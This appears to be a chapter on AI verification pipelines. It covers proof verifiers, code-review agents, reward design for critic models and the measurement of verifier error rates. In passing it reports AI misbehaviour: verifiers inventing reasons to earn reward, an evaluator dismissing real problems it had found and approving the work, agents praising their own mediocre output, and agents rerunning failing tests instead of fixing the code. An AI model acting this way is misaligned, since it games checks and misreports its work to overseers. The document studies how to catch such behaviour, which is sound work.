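This counterexample takes a few seconds to draw, yet experts had originally labeled the solution valid. The proof fails because its later steps use the strips to count moves. If three rectangles had met at a corner, the division would have broken the rule about corners and would not have been a valid counterexample. The validator's instructions therefore require it to check every condition before it accepts a counterexample.

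How large a gap must be to count as a defect depends on the work. Nie and colleagues gave the validator a separate standard for each set of proofs. For answers to competition problems, a missing argument is a reason to reject if it is both necessary and nontrivial. For research-level proofs, where experts accept sketches, the same omission may be minor if the solution states a coherent route to the result. If the developer leaves this standard out of the prompt, the verdict depends on whatever standard the model applies by default.

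The proposer also reads the solution more than once, first as a whole and then in parts. The system divides the solution in two, and may divide it again, and the proposer reads each part separately with the complete solution still available. It may report a missing required case only when reading the whole, since a case absent from one part may appear in another. Most of the benefit came from the first two rounds of division.

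### Witnesses that a computer can run

For software, the best evidence of a defect is usually a failing test. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends three kinds of test for code written by AI agents, and all three apply to the payment service.

An *end-to-end test* operates the running system as a user would. For example, it might add an item to a cart, pay, drop the connection before the reply arrives, let the app retry, and check that the customer's account shows exactly one payment. Osmani considers this the most valuable kind of test because it is hard to pass with a broken feature. It can also show which step failed, with a screenshot, while a test of one small part may only report a timeout.

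A *property test* starts from a statement that should hold for every input. For the payment service, this might be "the number of transactions never exceeds the number of different idempotency keys." A software library then generates thousands of inputs to look for one that makes the statement false, such as fifty retries in a row or two payments whose retries alternate. The inputs do not depend on what the producer thought might go wrong, although the statement might. A service that records no payments would also satisfy this statement, so the property test needs a companion test that checks that payments go through.

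A *differential test* runs an old system and a new one on the same inputs and compares the results. For example, a company that rewrites its payment service in another programming language can replay a sample of last week's requests through both versions and compare the recorded transactions. Osmani advises ignoring irrelevant differences, such as spacing, and keeping a list of intended changes.

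Differential testing is a form of reproduction in which the old system supplies the second result. It takes little extra work because the second implementation already exists. As with any reproduction, it misses any mistake that both versions share. If the new service fixes a mistake in the old one, the test reports a difference, and someone has to recognize it as an improvement.

A test can run without problems and still check the wrong thing. In one Veritas task, an agent had to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment included a placeholder program that always answered with the center of the plate. A verifier written by a general coding agent ran programs on signals from a healthy plate and checked only that each answer was a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. Veritas generated a verifier that simulated damage at three points,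 each 5.7 cm from the center, and required answers within 3 cm of the damage, so the placeholder failed. This verifier had no real damage data, but it could check the answers because it had set the location of the simulated damage itself.

A test should also check what happened instead of what the producer said about it. In a banking task, an agent had to verify a customer's identity, which leaves a record in the bank's database. The general coding agent's verifier accepted either that record or a conversation in which the agent asked for identity details and the customer gave a date of birth, so it passed a run with no verification record. Veritas instructs its verifiers to rely on the stored data over the conversation whenever the data can settle a requirement.

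Generated tests can also be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the verifiers that Veritas generated accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, with the occasional missing verdict counted as a rejection.

### Checking the reports

Veritas shows how to check defect reports. In its audit of the grading programs for a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, an AI agent read the programs for 82 tasks, about 43,000 lines of code, and looked for ways they would accept wrong work or reject correct work. The agent's reports then went through several checks.

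| Stage | Reports |
|---|---|
| The auditor reported a defect | 723 |
| The report cited code that exists | 715 |
| The report survived an attempt to refute it | 158 |
| The researchers executed a counterexample | 70 |
| The execution confirmed the defect | 36 |

The first check was whether the cited file and line existed and contained the code that the report described. Nearly all of the reports passed, so the auditor rarely invented its evidence. A second AI agent, the refuter, then saw only the report and the code, and any doubt counted as a refutation. It could reject a report because the auditor had misread the code, made up numbers, exaggerated the severity or mistaken intended behavior for a defect. It could also reject one because the program could never reach the code, or because another check would catch the problem first.

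Of the rejections, 83% were for reporting intended behavior as a defect or exaggerating severity, and only 4% were for misreading code or inventing numbers. The auditor mostly described the code correctly but overstated what was wrong with it. A check for fabricated quotations would therefore have caught few of the bad reports, so the refuter had to judge what the grading program was meant to do.

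Where possible, the researchers then turned a surviving report into a concrete solution and ran it through the real grading program. Of the 70 they tried, 38 gave a clear result, and 36 of those behaved as the report had predicted. One failed to run, and the other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not earn full marks in the researchers' setup. These results suggest that the refuter selected reports well, though the researchers could test fewer than half of the surviving reports. They did not run the reports that the refuter had rejected, so the audit doesn't show how many real defects the strict rule discarded.

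The confirmed defects were serious. One grading program checked a data-processing task by comparing five totals, and gave full marks even when every transaction belonged to "unknown customer." The researchers confirmed at least one defect in the graders for 27 of the 82 tasks. Including reports that survived refutation but were not confirmed by execution would raise this to 62. They keep the two figures separate, which is sensible for any verifier's findings, because an executed counterexample is much more reliable than an argument that nobody refuted.

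They also tested the auditor on one program they wrote to be correct and another with a planted defect. It reported nothing on the first and found the defect in the second. Two programs are too few to estimate its error rates, but the test shows that the auditor could return an empty list.

OSVerify's validator does a similar job for mathematical proofs. It classifies each reported error as not real, minor or substantial. It repeats this 16 times, and the system rejects a proof if the validator classifies the same error as substantial enough times. Separating the proposer from the validator allows the proposer's prompt to favor reporting errors and the validator's prompt to favor avoiding wrongful rejections. The proposer's instructions say to report when a crucial justification is clearly missing, because the validator will check the report. The validator's instructions say that wrongly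 rejecting a proof is worse than missing an error.

Nie and colleagues compared this arrangement with 16 independent verdicts on the whole proof, using gpt-oss-120b for both. They set each method's threshold to reject at most 5% of correct proofs. The arrangement raised the detection rate from 38% to 70% on the Putnam proofs, and from 36% to 58% on solutions to the FirstProof research problems.

The extra computation does not seem to explain the improvement. At about 128,000 tokens per Putnam proof, the two-role system caught 86% of the faulty proofs and voting caught 41%. However, the researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they scored, which probably inflates both percentages. When they set the threshold on 100 other correct proofs, the two-role system caught 45 of 58 faulty proofs and rejected 2 of 50 correct ones. With its threshold set the same way, voting could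 not reject any proof.

With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions held after revision. A verifier's report should therefore distinguish errors in a step from errors in the result, since authors need to fix both but only an error in the result is a reason to discard the paper.

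### Training a model to find defects

Instructions can only draw on abilities a model already has, but developers can also train a model as a verifier by *reinforcement learning*. The model produces many reports, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, called the reward. The choice of reward matters because a model may learn to earn it with useless reports.

McAleese and colleagues trained an early example, CriticGPT, from a model in the GPT-4 family. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. The programmers then compared several critiques of the altered code and rated the overall quality of each.

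A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these ratings, and its prediction became the reward for CriticGPT. The researchers also used it to choose among 28 candidate critiques of the same code, by the highest value of

reward model's score + length weight × number of quoted passages

A higher weight favors longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the model, though they did not know which balance was best.

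The inserted bugs made the ratings more reliable because a programmer who knows where a bug is can easily see whether a critique found it. Reviewers agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and models trained only on comparisons of those critiques did much worse. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

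CriticGPT also found real mistakes outside this exercise. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless." Where it reported a problem, human reviewers confirmed a serious one in 24% of cases. Second reviewers working without a critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of flawless-rated answers. The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had singled out, so the two figures do not measure how much it improves a person's reviewing. CriticGPT still invented bugs much more often than people did, and inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally.

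DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trains a verifier for mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the problems it finds and gives the proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored the training proofs on the same scale. At first, the reward depended only on whether the verifier used the required format and how close its score *s′* came to the experts' score *s*:

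reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Shao and colleagues noticed a loophole. A verifier could give a flawed proof the right score and invent the reason, and still earn the full reward. They therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, a second model that checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The new reward multiplies the old one by the meta-verifier's rating of the report:

reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's rating

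The table applies both formulas to a proof with a fatal error, which the experts scored 0. Each report uses the correct format.

| Verifier's report | Verifier's score | Meta-verifier's rating | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only an invented error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The real error and an invented one | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No error | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

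The last row shows that the meta-verifier does not penalize missed errors. Under its instructions, it should accept a report that lists no defects even if the proof has obvious ones. The omission has to be caught by comparing the verifier's score with the experts' score. This works if the verifier misses every error, but not if it finds one fatal error and overlooks two others. In that case, the score is still right and the reported error is real, so the verifier gets the full reward.

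Adding the meta-verifier raised the average rating of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also supplied these ratings, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

Later in training, Shao and colleagues no longer needed people to label new proofs. The verifier examined each proof many times, and meta-verification checked every report of a problem. If it confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no reported problems, the proof received full marks. The labels agreed well with expert judgments in spot checks. But if the verifier misses a certain kind of flaw on every attempt, this procedure will give a flawed proof full marks and train the next verifier to accept it.

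In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) also trained verifiers without human labels, but to judge individual steps. They had a model check every step of each solution 16 times and used the majority verdict as the label. These labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The resulting verifier did slightly better than one trained with labels from a model that had the answer key. The researchers explain that a model that knows the final answer tends to approve bad steps that lead to it and reject good steps in solutions that reach a wrong answer.

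Some researchers have instead trained the producer to check its own work. Shao and colleagues had their proof writer assess each proof it wrote, with 76% of the reward's weight on the proof and 24% on the honesty and accuracy of the assessment. A wrong proof therefore earns some reward if the assessment describes its flaws accurately, but none if the assessment claims it is perfect. *FABSVer* (2026) likewise trains a model to solve a problem and verify its solution in one pass. This takes less compute than running a separate verifier, but the model checks its answer with the reasoning that produced it still in context.

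Nie and colleagues kept the roles separate and trained only OSVerify's validator. Its reward is 1 if its verdict on a reported error matches the label, and 0 otherwise. For a correct proof, the right verdict is always "not real" or "minor." For a faulty proof, a model with the reference answer judged each reported error five times, and the researchers kept the error as substantial if at least three judgments agreed. The resulting training set had 1,687 examples, slightly more than half of them false or minor errors. The validator gets no reward for confirming a false alarm, and rejecting everything does not maximize its reward.

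With at most 5% of correct proofs rejected, training raised the detection rate from 70% to 90% on the Putnam proofs and from 58% to 62% on FirstProof, whose problems were not in the training data. Training did not improve the rate on a third set, Hard2Verify. The untrained validator already confirmed an error in almost every faulty proof where the proposer had found one, and training the validator cannot help with defects that the proposer never reports.

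## How agent pipelines separate production from checking

Even a well-trained verifier is of little use if the producer can ignore its reports, or if nobody has decided when the checking should end. The pipeline around the two agents settles both questions. Most pipelines that separate production from checking use some version of this loop:

1. Agree on acceptance criteria, the conditions that the finished work must meet.
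2. Have the producer do the work.
3. Hand the work to a verifier without the producer's reasoning.
4. Have the verifier check it in a fresh context.
5. Return the verifier's reports to the producer, each with a witness.
6. Have the producer repair the defects or dispute the reports.
7. Check the repaired work.
8. Stop when the work passes or the loop reaches a limit.

### Choices within the loop

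As with a verification contract, the criteria are set before the work begins so that the producer can't tailor them to its output. A developer can write them alone or let the agents take part. Agents will write more detailed criteria than a busy developer would, but the producer may propose criteria that are easy to meet.

Criteria also shape the work if the producer can read them. In experiments with website design, Anthropic gave the same criteria to the producer and the verifier. Describing the best designs as "museum quality" in the criteria made the websites look more alike. Even before the producer received any feedback, its websites were better than those made without the criteria. Some of the benefit of a checking pipeline may therefore come from stating the criteria clearly.

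Having the producer run the existing tests before the handover takes little effort and catches obvious failures before they reach the verifier. Asking the producer to judge its own work is less useful. In the same experiments, agents confidently praised their own designs even when a person would have called them mediocre.

**What the verifier may see.** A verifier that doesn't see the producer's reasoning is less likely to adopt the producer's early guesses, but it also can't tell which decisions were deliberate. Suppose the developer told the producer to delete idempotency keys after 24 hours. A verifier that never saw this instruction may report that a retry two days later would cause a double charge. The instruction belongs in the specification, which means extra writing. In a training guide from Anthropic, the reviewer compares the code with a written specification and an implementation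 plan. The plan can include some of the producer's framing, so it is safer to judge the work by the specification and treat the plan as background.

Barring the verifier from editing the work keeps it from becoming a second producer, but every small correction then requires an extra exchange between the agents. A verifier that needs to add test code can do so in its own copy of the work.

A verifier that suggests fixes saves the producer some effort, but its suggestions can also lead to unnecessary changes. Imbue (2026), an AI company, studied cases in which acting on a review made correct code worse. The repairing agent often changed more than the reported problem required and broke something that had worked, which Imbue calls overreach. In one case, a reviewer flagged a memory leak, some unused code and a typo in a program that had scored 16 out of 17. Imbue gave a repairing agent either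 the full comments, which ran to over 6,000 characters, or summaries of under 1,000, and concluded that the extra detail enabled overreach. A short report can still include a witness, which demonstrates the failure without telling the producer how to rewrite the code.

If the producer has the last word in a dispute with the verifier, false alarms do little harm, but the producer can also dismiss real defects. Giving the verifier the last word may force the producer to "repair" sound work. A third agent or a person can instead examine the witness and decide, but this takes another model call or someone's time.

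After a repair, checking all the work again takes about as much effort as the first check and may produce new complaints about parts that passed before. Checking only the repair takes less effort but can miss its effects elsewhere. For example, a repair to a payment service's retry logic might change how the service stores transactions and break the refund code, which nobody had edited. Rerunning all the automated tests can catch some of these effects with little effort, if the tests are reliable. Osmani warns that when tests fail at random, an agent learns to rerun them instead of fixing the code.

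### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

After the website experiments, the same developer at Anthropic built a pipeline that creates complete applications from a short request, and described it in March 2026. It has a separate evaluator because the agents tended to praise their own work. The evaluator was also lenient at first, but the developer found it much easier to make a separate agent skeptical than to make the producer critical of its own work.

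A planner first expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification, leaving out most technical details because a mistake in them would affect everything built afterwards. The generator (the producer) then builds one feature at a time in stages called sprints, and the evaluator is the verifier.

Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a contract. They communicate through files, so the agreement exists outside either agent's conversation. The contract for one sprint, on a tool for designing video game levels, had 27 criteria.

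When the generator finishes, the evaluator uses a browser-control tool called Playwright to click through the running application as a user would. It also tests the server and inspects the database's contents. It then scores the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below a fixed minimum, the sprint fails, and the generator receives detailed findings on what to repair.

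In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tended to test only the obvious uses of a feature. The developer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments they disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable, although the evaluator still missed bugs in features deep in the application.

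The fixed minimums do not fully prevent the evaluator from excusing faults, because it also assigns the scores. A stricter design would have ordinary code fail the sprint whenever the evaluator records an unmet criterion. The evaluator could then no longer pass a sprint after recording a fault, but a single false alarm could block a sound sprint.

The developer compared the pipeline with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The pipeline cost over 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked fine at first, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The pipeline's program produced a game the developer could play, though it had some faults, such as a wall too high to jump over.

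This comparison rests on a few runs judged by the person who built the pipeline. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluator, because the planner had turned the one-sentence request into 16 features spread over ten sprints, so the pipeline was attempting a much larger program, and the single agent had no comparable budget for further attempts. Osmani reports a somewhat more direct comparison from Anthropic's internal tests, in which agents generated structured files. Having a separate grader check the work against a rubric raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop. That was the best result, not the average, and the gains were largest on the hardest problems.

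Because the pipeline was slow and expensive, the developer tried to simplify it. The first attempt removed too much and performed worse. It was hard to tell which missing part was responsible, so the developer began removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, which gave the developer another reason to simplify. Opus 4.6 worked well without sprints, and the evaluator did not need to run until the end of the build. The evaluator became "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the model already handled reliably, but it still helped on parts of an application near the limit of what the model could do.

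One such application was a browser-based music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build. The evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline, although the specification called for features of this kind. In the next round, it found that the record button did not record anything. Its feedback on how the music sounded was less helpful because Claude cannot hear.

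Developers with a similar pipeline should therefore test whether the evaluator is still worth its cost each time they change models. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6, and these can probably do more tasks without an evaluator, but developers also give them harder tasks.

### Huang and Yang's mathematics pipeline

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), the verifier checks mathematical proofs only by reading them. The pipeline attempts problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for high-school students, without web search, code or any other tools.

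The producer writes a solution and then tries to improve it before the verifier sees it. The extra step mainly gives the model more room to reason, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per query and almost always used them all on its first attempt. The producer's instructions require a detailed proof without commentary or failed attempts, so the written solution is already separate from the reasoning behind it.

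The verifier then checks the proof step by step and writes a bug report. Its instructions say that it is a verifier, "NOT a solver," and must not correct anything. Its next step after finding a problem depends on the kind of problem.

A *critical error* breaks the logic of the proof. For example, a solution might rely on the false claim that if A > B and C > D, then A − C > B − D. A counterexample is 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, since 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 0. The verifier explains the error and skips every later step that depends on it, but still checks independent parts, such as another case of the proof.

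A *justification gap* is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete. The verifier explains what is missing, assumes the conclusion holds, and continues. This lets one report cover the whole proof. A verifier that stopped at the first gap might need a separate round for each gap.

An optional review step removes false issues from the bug report. The producer then revises the proof. If it disagrees with a reported issue, its instructions encourage it to rewrite the passage so that the verifier is less likely to misunderstand it. Huang and Yang compare this to peer review, where an author may clarify a passage that a referee misread. This avoids the need for an adjudicator, and the producer can't overrule the verifier because the proof still has to pass. But the producer may also reword a wrong step until it sounds convincing.

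The pipeline accepts a proof only if the verifier passes it five times. It rejects one if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing. Requiring several clean passes is especially important in a loop, since each round gives faulty work another chance to get through. Suppose the verifier overlooks a certain error 20% of the time, and the producer never manages to fix it. If one clean report were enough, the chance of accepting the proof within ten rounds would be

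1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If a verifier has a 20% chance of missing an error, requiring five clean passes in the same round lowers the chance of accepting the flawed proof to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, per round and about 0.3% over ten rounds. This holds only for errors that the verifier misses at random, not for ones it always misses. Requiring five passes also produces more false alarms, but these usually lead to another round of revision rather than the loss of the whole proof.

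The pipeline solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 competition with each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5). MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions, had tried the same models without the pipeline. They scored between 21.4% and 38.1% when each chose the best of its own 32 attempts. MathArena also ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a competition for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

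Neither comparison matched the budgets, and the pipeline also gave the producer different instructions and more chances to revise. The results therefore suggest that the whole pipeline works well, but they do not show how much the verifier contributes. Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rates, but their impression from long use was that it seldom missed critical errors and that the issues it called critical almost always needed some revision. They also noticed that it sometimes reported gaps that a mathematician would not consider gaps.

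### The Claude Code team's review process

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude writes about 90% of its code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the team checks so much AI-written code with a limited number of people. The unit of work is a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

Most of the checking begins before the pull request is opened. Claude runs the tests and builds the program, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the customer version, each agent looks for a different class of problem.

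Other agents then vote on each finding, and the system posts only the findings that pass. If four of five reviewers overlook a bug, a vote on the whole change would approve it, but under the team's process the one agent that noticed the bug can report it, and the voters only have to judge whether that report is right. All the hunters and voters are Claude, however, so they may share blind spots, as paddo objects.

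A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review or a failed automatic test blocks the merge. A model then classifies the change by risk to determine whether zero, one or two people must approve it. According to paddo, a person must always approve changes to some parts of the code, including billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure the automatic tests, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

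The team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without any increase in incidents or in changes undone after the merge. Wang explains that saving time on review would be pointless if people spent that time fixing what bad code broke.

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and better models or smaller changes could also have lowered the share. The total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

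Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, gives earlier figures for the company as a whole. The share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the system. Among pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, 84% received findings, with an average of 7.5. For those under 50 lines, the share was 31% and the average was 0.5.

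More comments do not necessarily mean better code. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but they may not have bothered to mark doubtful comments they ignored. Still, the system has caught some serious defects. In one case, a one-line change looked routine but would have prevented a service from authenticating its users. The engineer who wrote it said they would not have caught the problem alone. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25.

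The customer version gives the reviewer less authority than the team's own process does. Its findings never block a merge by themselves, but a company can write a rule that blocks the merge if there are any important findings.

In November 2026, Anthropic added agents for the later steps of the loop. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the product divides authority among three agents. Code Review looks for defects. PR Steward repairs them and explains how to undo its changes, but cannot approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals applies the team's written policy, which can let it approve routine changes and require a person to approve others. Anthropic recommends that most customers start by letting Claude Approvals observe, without requiring its approval.

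Developers can also run the loop themselves with the /ship command, which Osmani explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026). Claude creates the pull request, reviews it, and fixes the findings it judges valid. The agent making the repairs therefore also settles disputes about the findings, at least until a person or a merge rule intervenes. If the developer asks Claude to read another bot's comments, it checks each one against the code.

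The command does not commit changes to files that set rules, including the instructions for reviewers. The developer has to commit those changes separately, which makes it harder for an agent to relax its own check unnoticed.

### When to stop

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. At the average price of the reviewer's customer version, fifty reviews would cost between $750 and $1,250. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

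A loop can run this long even when every round seems productive, and false alarms are one reason. If a verifier complains about sound work with probability *f* in each round, the average number of rounds needed to get a clean report is

1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

This is 2 rounds if *f* is 50%, 10 if it is 90%, and 50 if it is 98%. A verifier told to find something every time will never return a clean report.

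Repairs can also create new defects. Suppose a review finds 8 defects, and every two repairs introduce one new defect on average. If the verifier finds all the new defects, it will find about 4 in the next round, then 2, then 1. But if each repair introduces one new defect, it will find about 8 in every round, however long the loop runs. paddo had a large pull request in which each round found more bugs in refund handling. Many were real, but the developer suspects that the previous round's fixes introduced some of them.

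The verifier may also keep extending its search. InfoQ mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that existed before the change. Those bugs may be real and worth fixing, but a verifier can keep finding them almost indefinitely in a large program, and they don't show whether the proposed change is ready.

Several rules in Anthropic's *Code Review* can help a review loop finish. The reviewer labels bugs that existed before the change, so the author can deal with them separately. A team can limit the number of minor comments per review, or tell the reviewer to report only important findings after the first round. Without these limits, style comments alone could keep a one-line fix in review for seven rounds.

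A limit on the number of review rounds is also useful, but the pipeline needs a rule for what happens when the limit is reached. Accepting the work would reward the producer for failing to fix it. If new defects keep turning up in the same place, it makes more sense to ask the producer to rethink the design. For example, a payment service might handle timeouts, lost replies and server restarts with separate pieces of code, and each review might find another situation that the code doesn't handle. A database rule that rejects a second transaction with the same idempotency key could prevent the whole group of defects.

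*14 什麼時候該收手？* ("When should you stop?"; Cyclonetw, 2026) describes a review that ran to twelve rounds. Afterward, the developer wrote down four ways a review could end and what would happen in each case.

| State of the review | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nothing left that affects correctness or security | The pipeline may merge the change |
| Only wording, layout or naming issues left | The pipeline may merge it and keep the comments for later |
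| Substantive defects remain after two rounds | A person decides whether to allow another round |
| The change involves secrets, personal data or a forced overwrite of the code's history | Everything stops immediately |

On a later pull request, the first round found four defects and the second found three new ones. The agent had to list what remained and wait. Cyclonetw approved a third round, but only to check the changes made since the second. The third round confirmed all three repairs and found nothing new. A limited check saves money and concentrates on the newest code, but it could miss a defect elsewhere that both earlier rounds overlooked.

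The last version isn't always the best. In the website experiments at Anthropic, each design went through 5 to 15 versions. Later ones were usually better, but the developer regularly preferred one from the middle, and the code tended to become more complex as the generator responded to feedback. A pipeline should therefore keep earlier versions in case later repairs make the work worse.

### The three pipelines compared

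| | Application builder | Mathematics pipeline | Claude Code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information shared | Specification, negotiated contract and running application, with messages passed as files | Written solution going to the verifier, and bug report going back | The change and the surrounding code, with a fresh-context review before the pull request |
| Tools | Browser, server and database | None | Tests, builds and access to the codebase |
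| Authority | The evaluator can fail a sprint, and the generator makes the repairs | The verifier cannot correct the proof. The producer can dispute a report but still needs the verifier to pass the proof | Open findings block the merge, and a classifier decides how many people must approve |
| Stopping rule | In the sprint version, every score must reach its minimum | Five clean passes, or rejection if serious problems persist | No open findings, passing tests and any required approvals. After three rounds, the author rethinks the change |

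Some of these differences make sense given how easily people can correct a mistake later. The Claude Code team releases changes to Anthropic employees first, then gradually to everyone else, and can quickly turn off or revert a faulty feature. It can therefore let some low-risk changes through without human approval. A competitor at the Olympiad can't withdraw a proof after handing it in, so it is worth putting more effort into checking a proof before accepting it.

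## Measuring what a verifier misses and what it flags wrongly

A verifier's authority in a pipeline should depend on how often it is right. A developer can measure this on work whose defects are already known. The producer should make no repairs during the test, because its skill at repair might hide how vague or precise the verifier's reports are.

### Where known defects come from

The quickest way to get known defects is to add them to sound work, as Sion and April did with their web services. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did the same with 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They had a language model add errors in citations, mathematics and numbers, as well as general errors such as an abstract that contradicts the paper. Each type had three levels of severity. For example, a subtle numerical error changed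 the second decimal place of a number in the abstract, while a blatant one made a set of percentages add up to more than 100.

Someone who plants defects to test a verifier knows where they are, but also decides which kinds to include. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A test with only inserted mistakes would not have revealed this weakness.

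Software tools can also create defects by making small changes to a working program, such as deleting a line or replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to." Programmers call the altered programs mutants. The share of mutants that a set of tests catches is its mutation score, which Sion and April also reported. A tool can produce thousands of mutants with little effort, but the changes are small and local, unlike defects that result from misunderstanding a requirement. Some mutants are not defective, and a verifier is right not to flag them. For example, changing "more than 0" to "at least 1" has no effect in a payment service that counts whole transactions.

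Defects that people discovered in real use are more realistic than seeded ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) uses errors that led to published corrections or retractions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found over half of the 29 errors in equations or proofs across 26 mathematics and computer science papers. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, the same model found between 2% and 62% of the seeded mathematical errors, depending on the field and the model's instructions. A detection rate on one set of defects may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

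Collections of real defects contain only defects that someone eventually found, so they leave out any that are too hard for anyone to find. Retraction notices and bug fixes are also public, so a model may have read about a defect during training.

Experts can instead examine ordinary work and label its defects, which gives a realistic mixture of sound and defective work. This takes them a lot of time, and they often disagree. Chen and colleagues had two reviewers with finance backgrounds examine 186 of the exam-style tasks that VADE had produced. One found a substantive problem in 14 tasks and the other in 5, with only 4 tasks in common. One reviewer later rechecked the 15 flagged tasks and confirmed problems in 12.

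### Why a test needs sound work

A test must include sound work to reveal a verifier that flags everything, and some models come close to doing so. *Do Large Language models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes a test in which three older open models read articles from eight journals and judged whether each contained "clear errors." Gemma 3 27B found clear errors in almost all of the articles, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in over 90% of the articles from six of the journals. Had the test included only retracted articles, both models would have looked like excellent reviewers.

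*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing verifiers on pairs, each containing a faulty version and a clean version of the same recorded session of a personal-assistant agent. The faults included false claims of success and actions that had no effect. Because both versions share the same task, a verifier that flags only the faulty one is probably responding to the fault and not to a long or confusing session. The table shows the results on 637 pairs for four of the verifiers, all using GPT-5.6 Sol.

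| Verifier | Faulty versions flagged | Clean versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron, the researchers' own system | 97% | 2% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% |
| Gandalf, given the full record of the session | 74% | 7% |
| Autorubric, given only the agent's final response | 51% | 68% |

Without the clean versions, Agent-as-a-Judge would have ranked above Gandalf, although it raised six times as many false alarms. Autorubric flagged clean versions more often than faulty ones, so its verdicts were worse than guessing. Sauron's lead might be smaller on faults that someone else designed.

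### What happens when defects are rare

Half of the versions in that test were faulty, which is far more than in most ordinary work, and precision falls as defects become rarer, as it did in the payment-service example. If *p* is the share of work that is defective, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are defective, and a verifier has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It correctly flags 80 of the defective drafts and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound ones, so its precision is 47%. It passes the other 830 drafts, 20 of which are defective. The table shows what the same verifier would do if fewer drafts were defective.

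| Defective drafts in 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Drafts passed | Defective drafts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 830 | 20 (2.4%) |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 865 | 10 (1.2%) |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 893 | 2 (0.2%) |

With 100 defective drafts, a person who investigates every flag reads about two drafts for each real defect found. With 10, the person reads more than 13 drafts for each one and may well start to ignore the flags.

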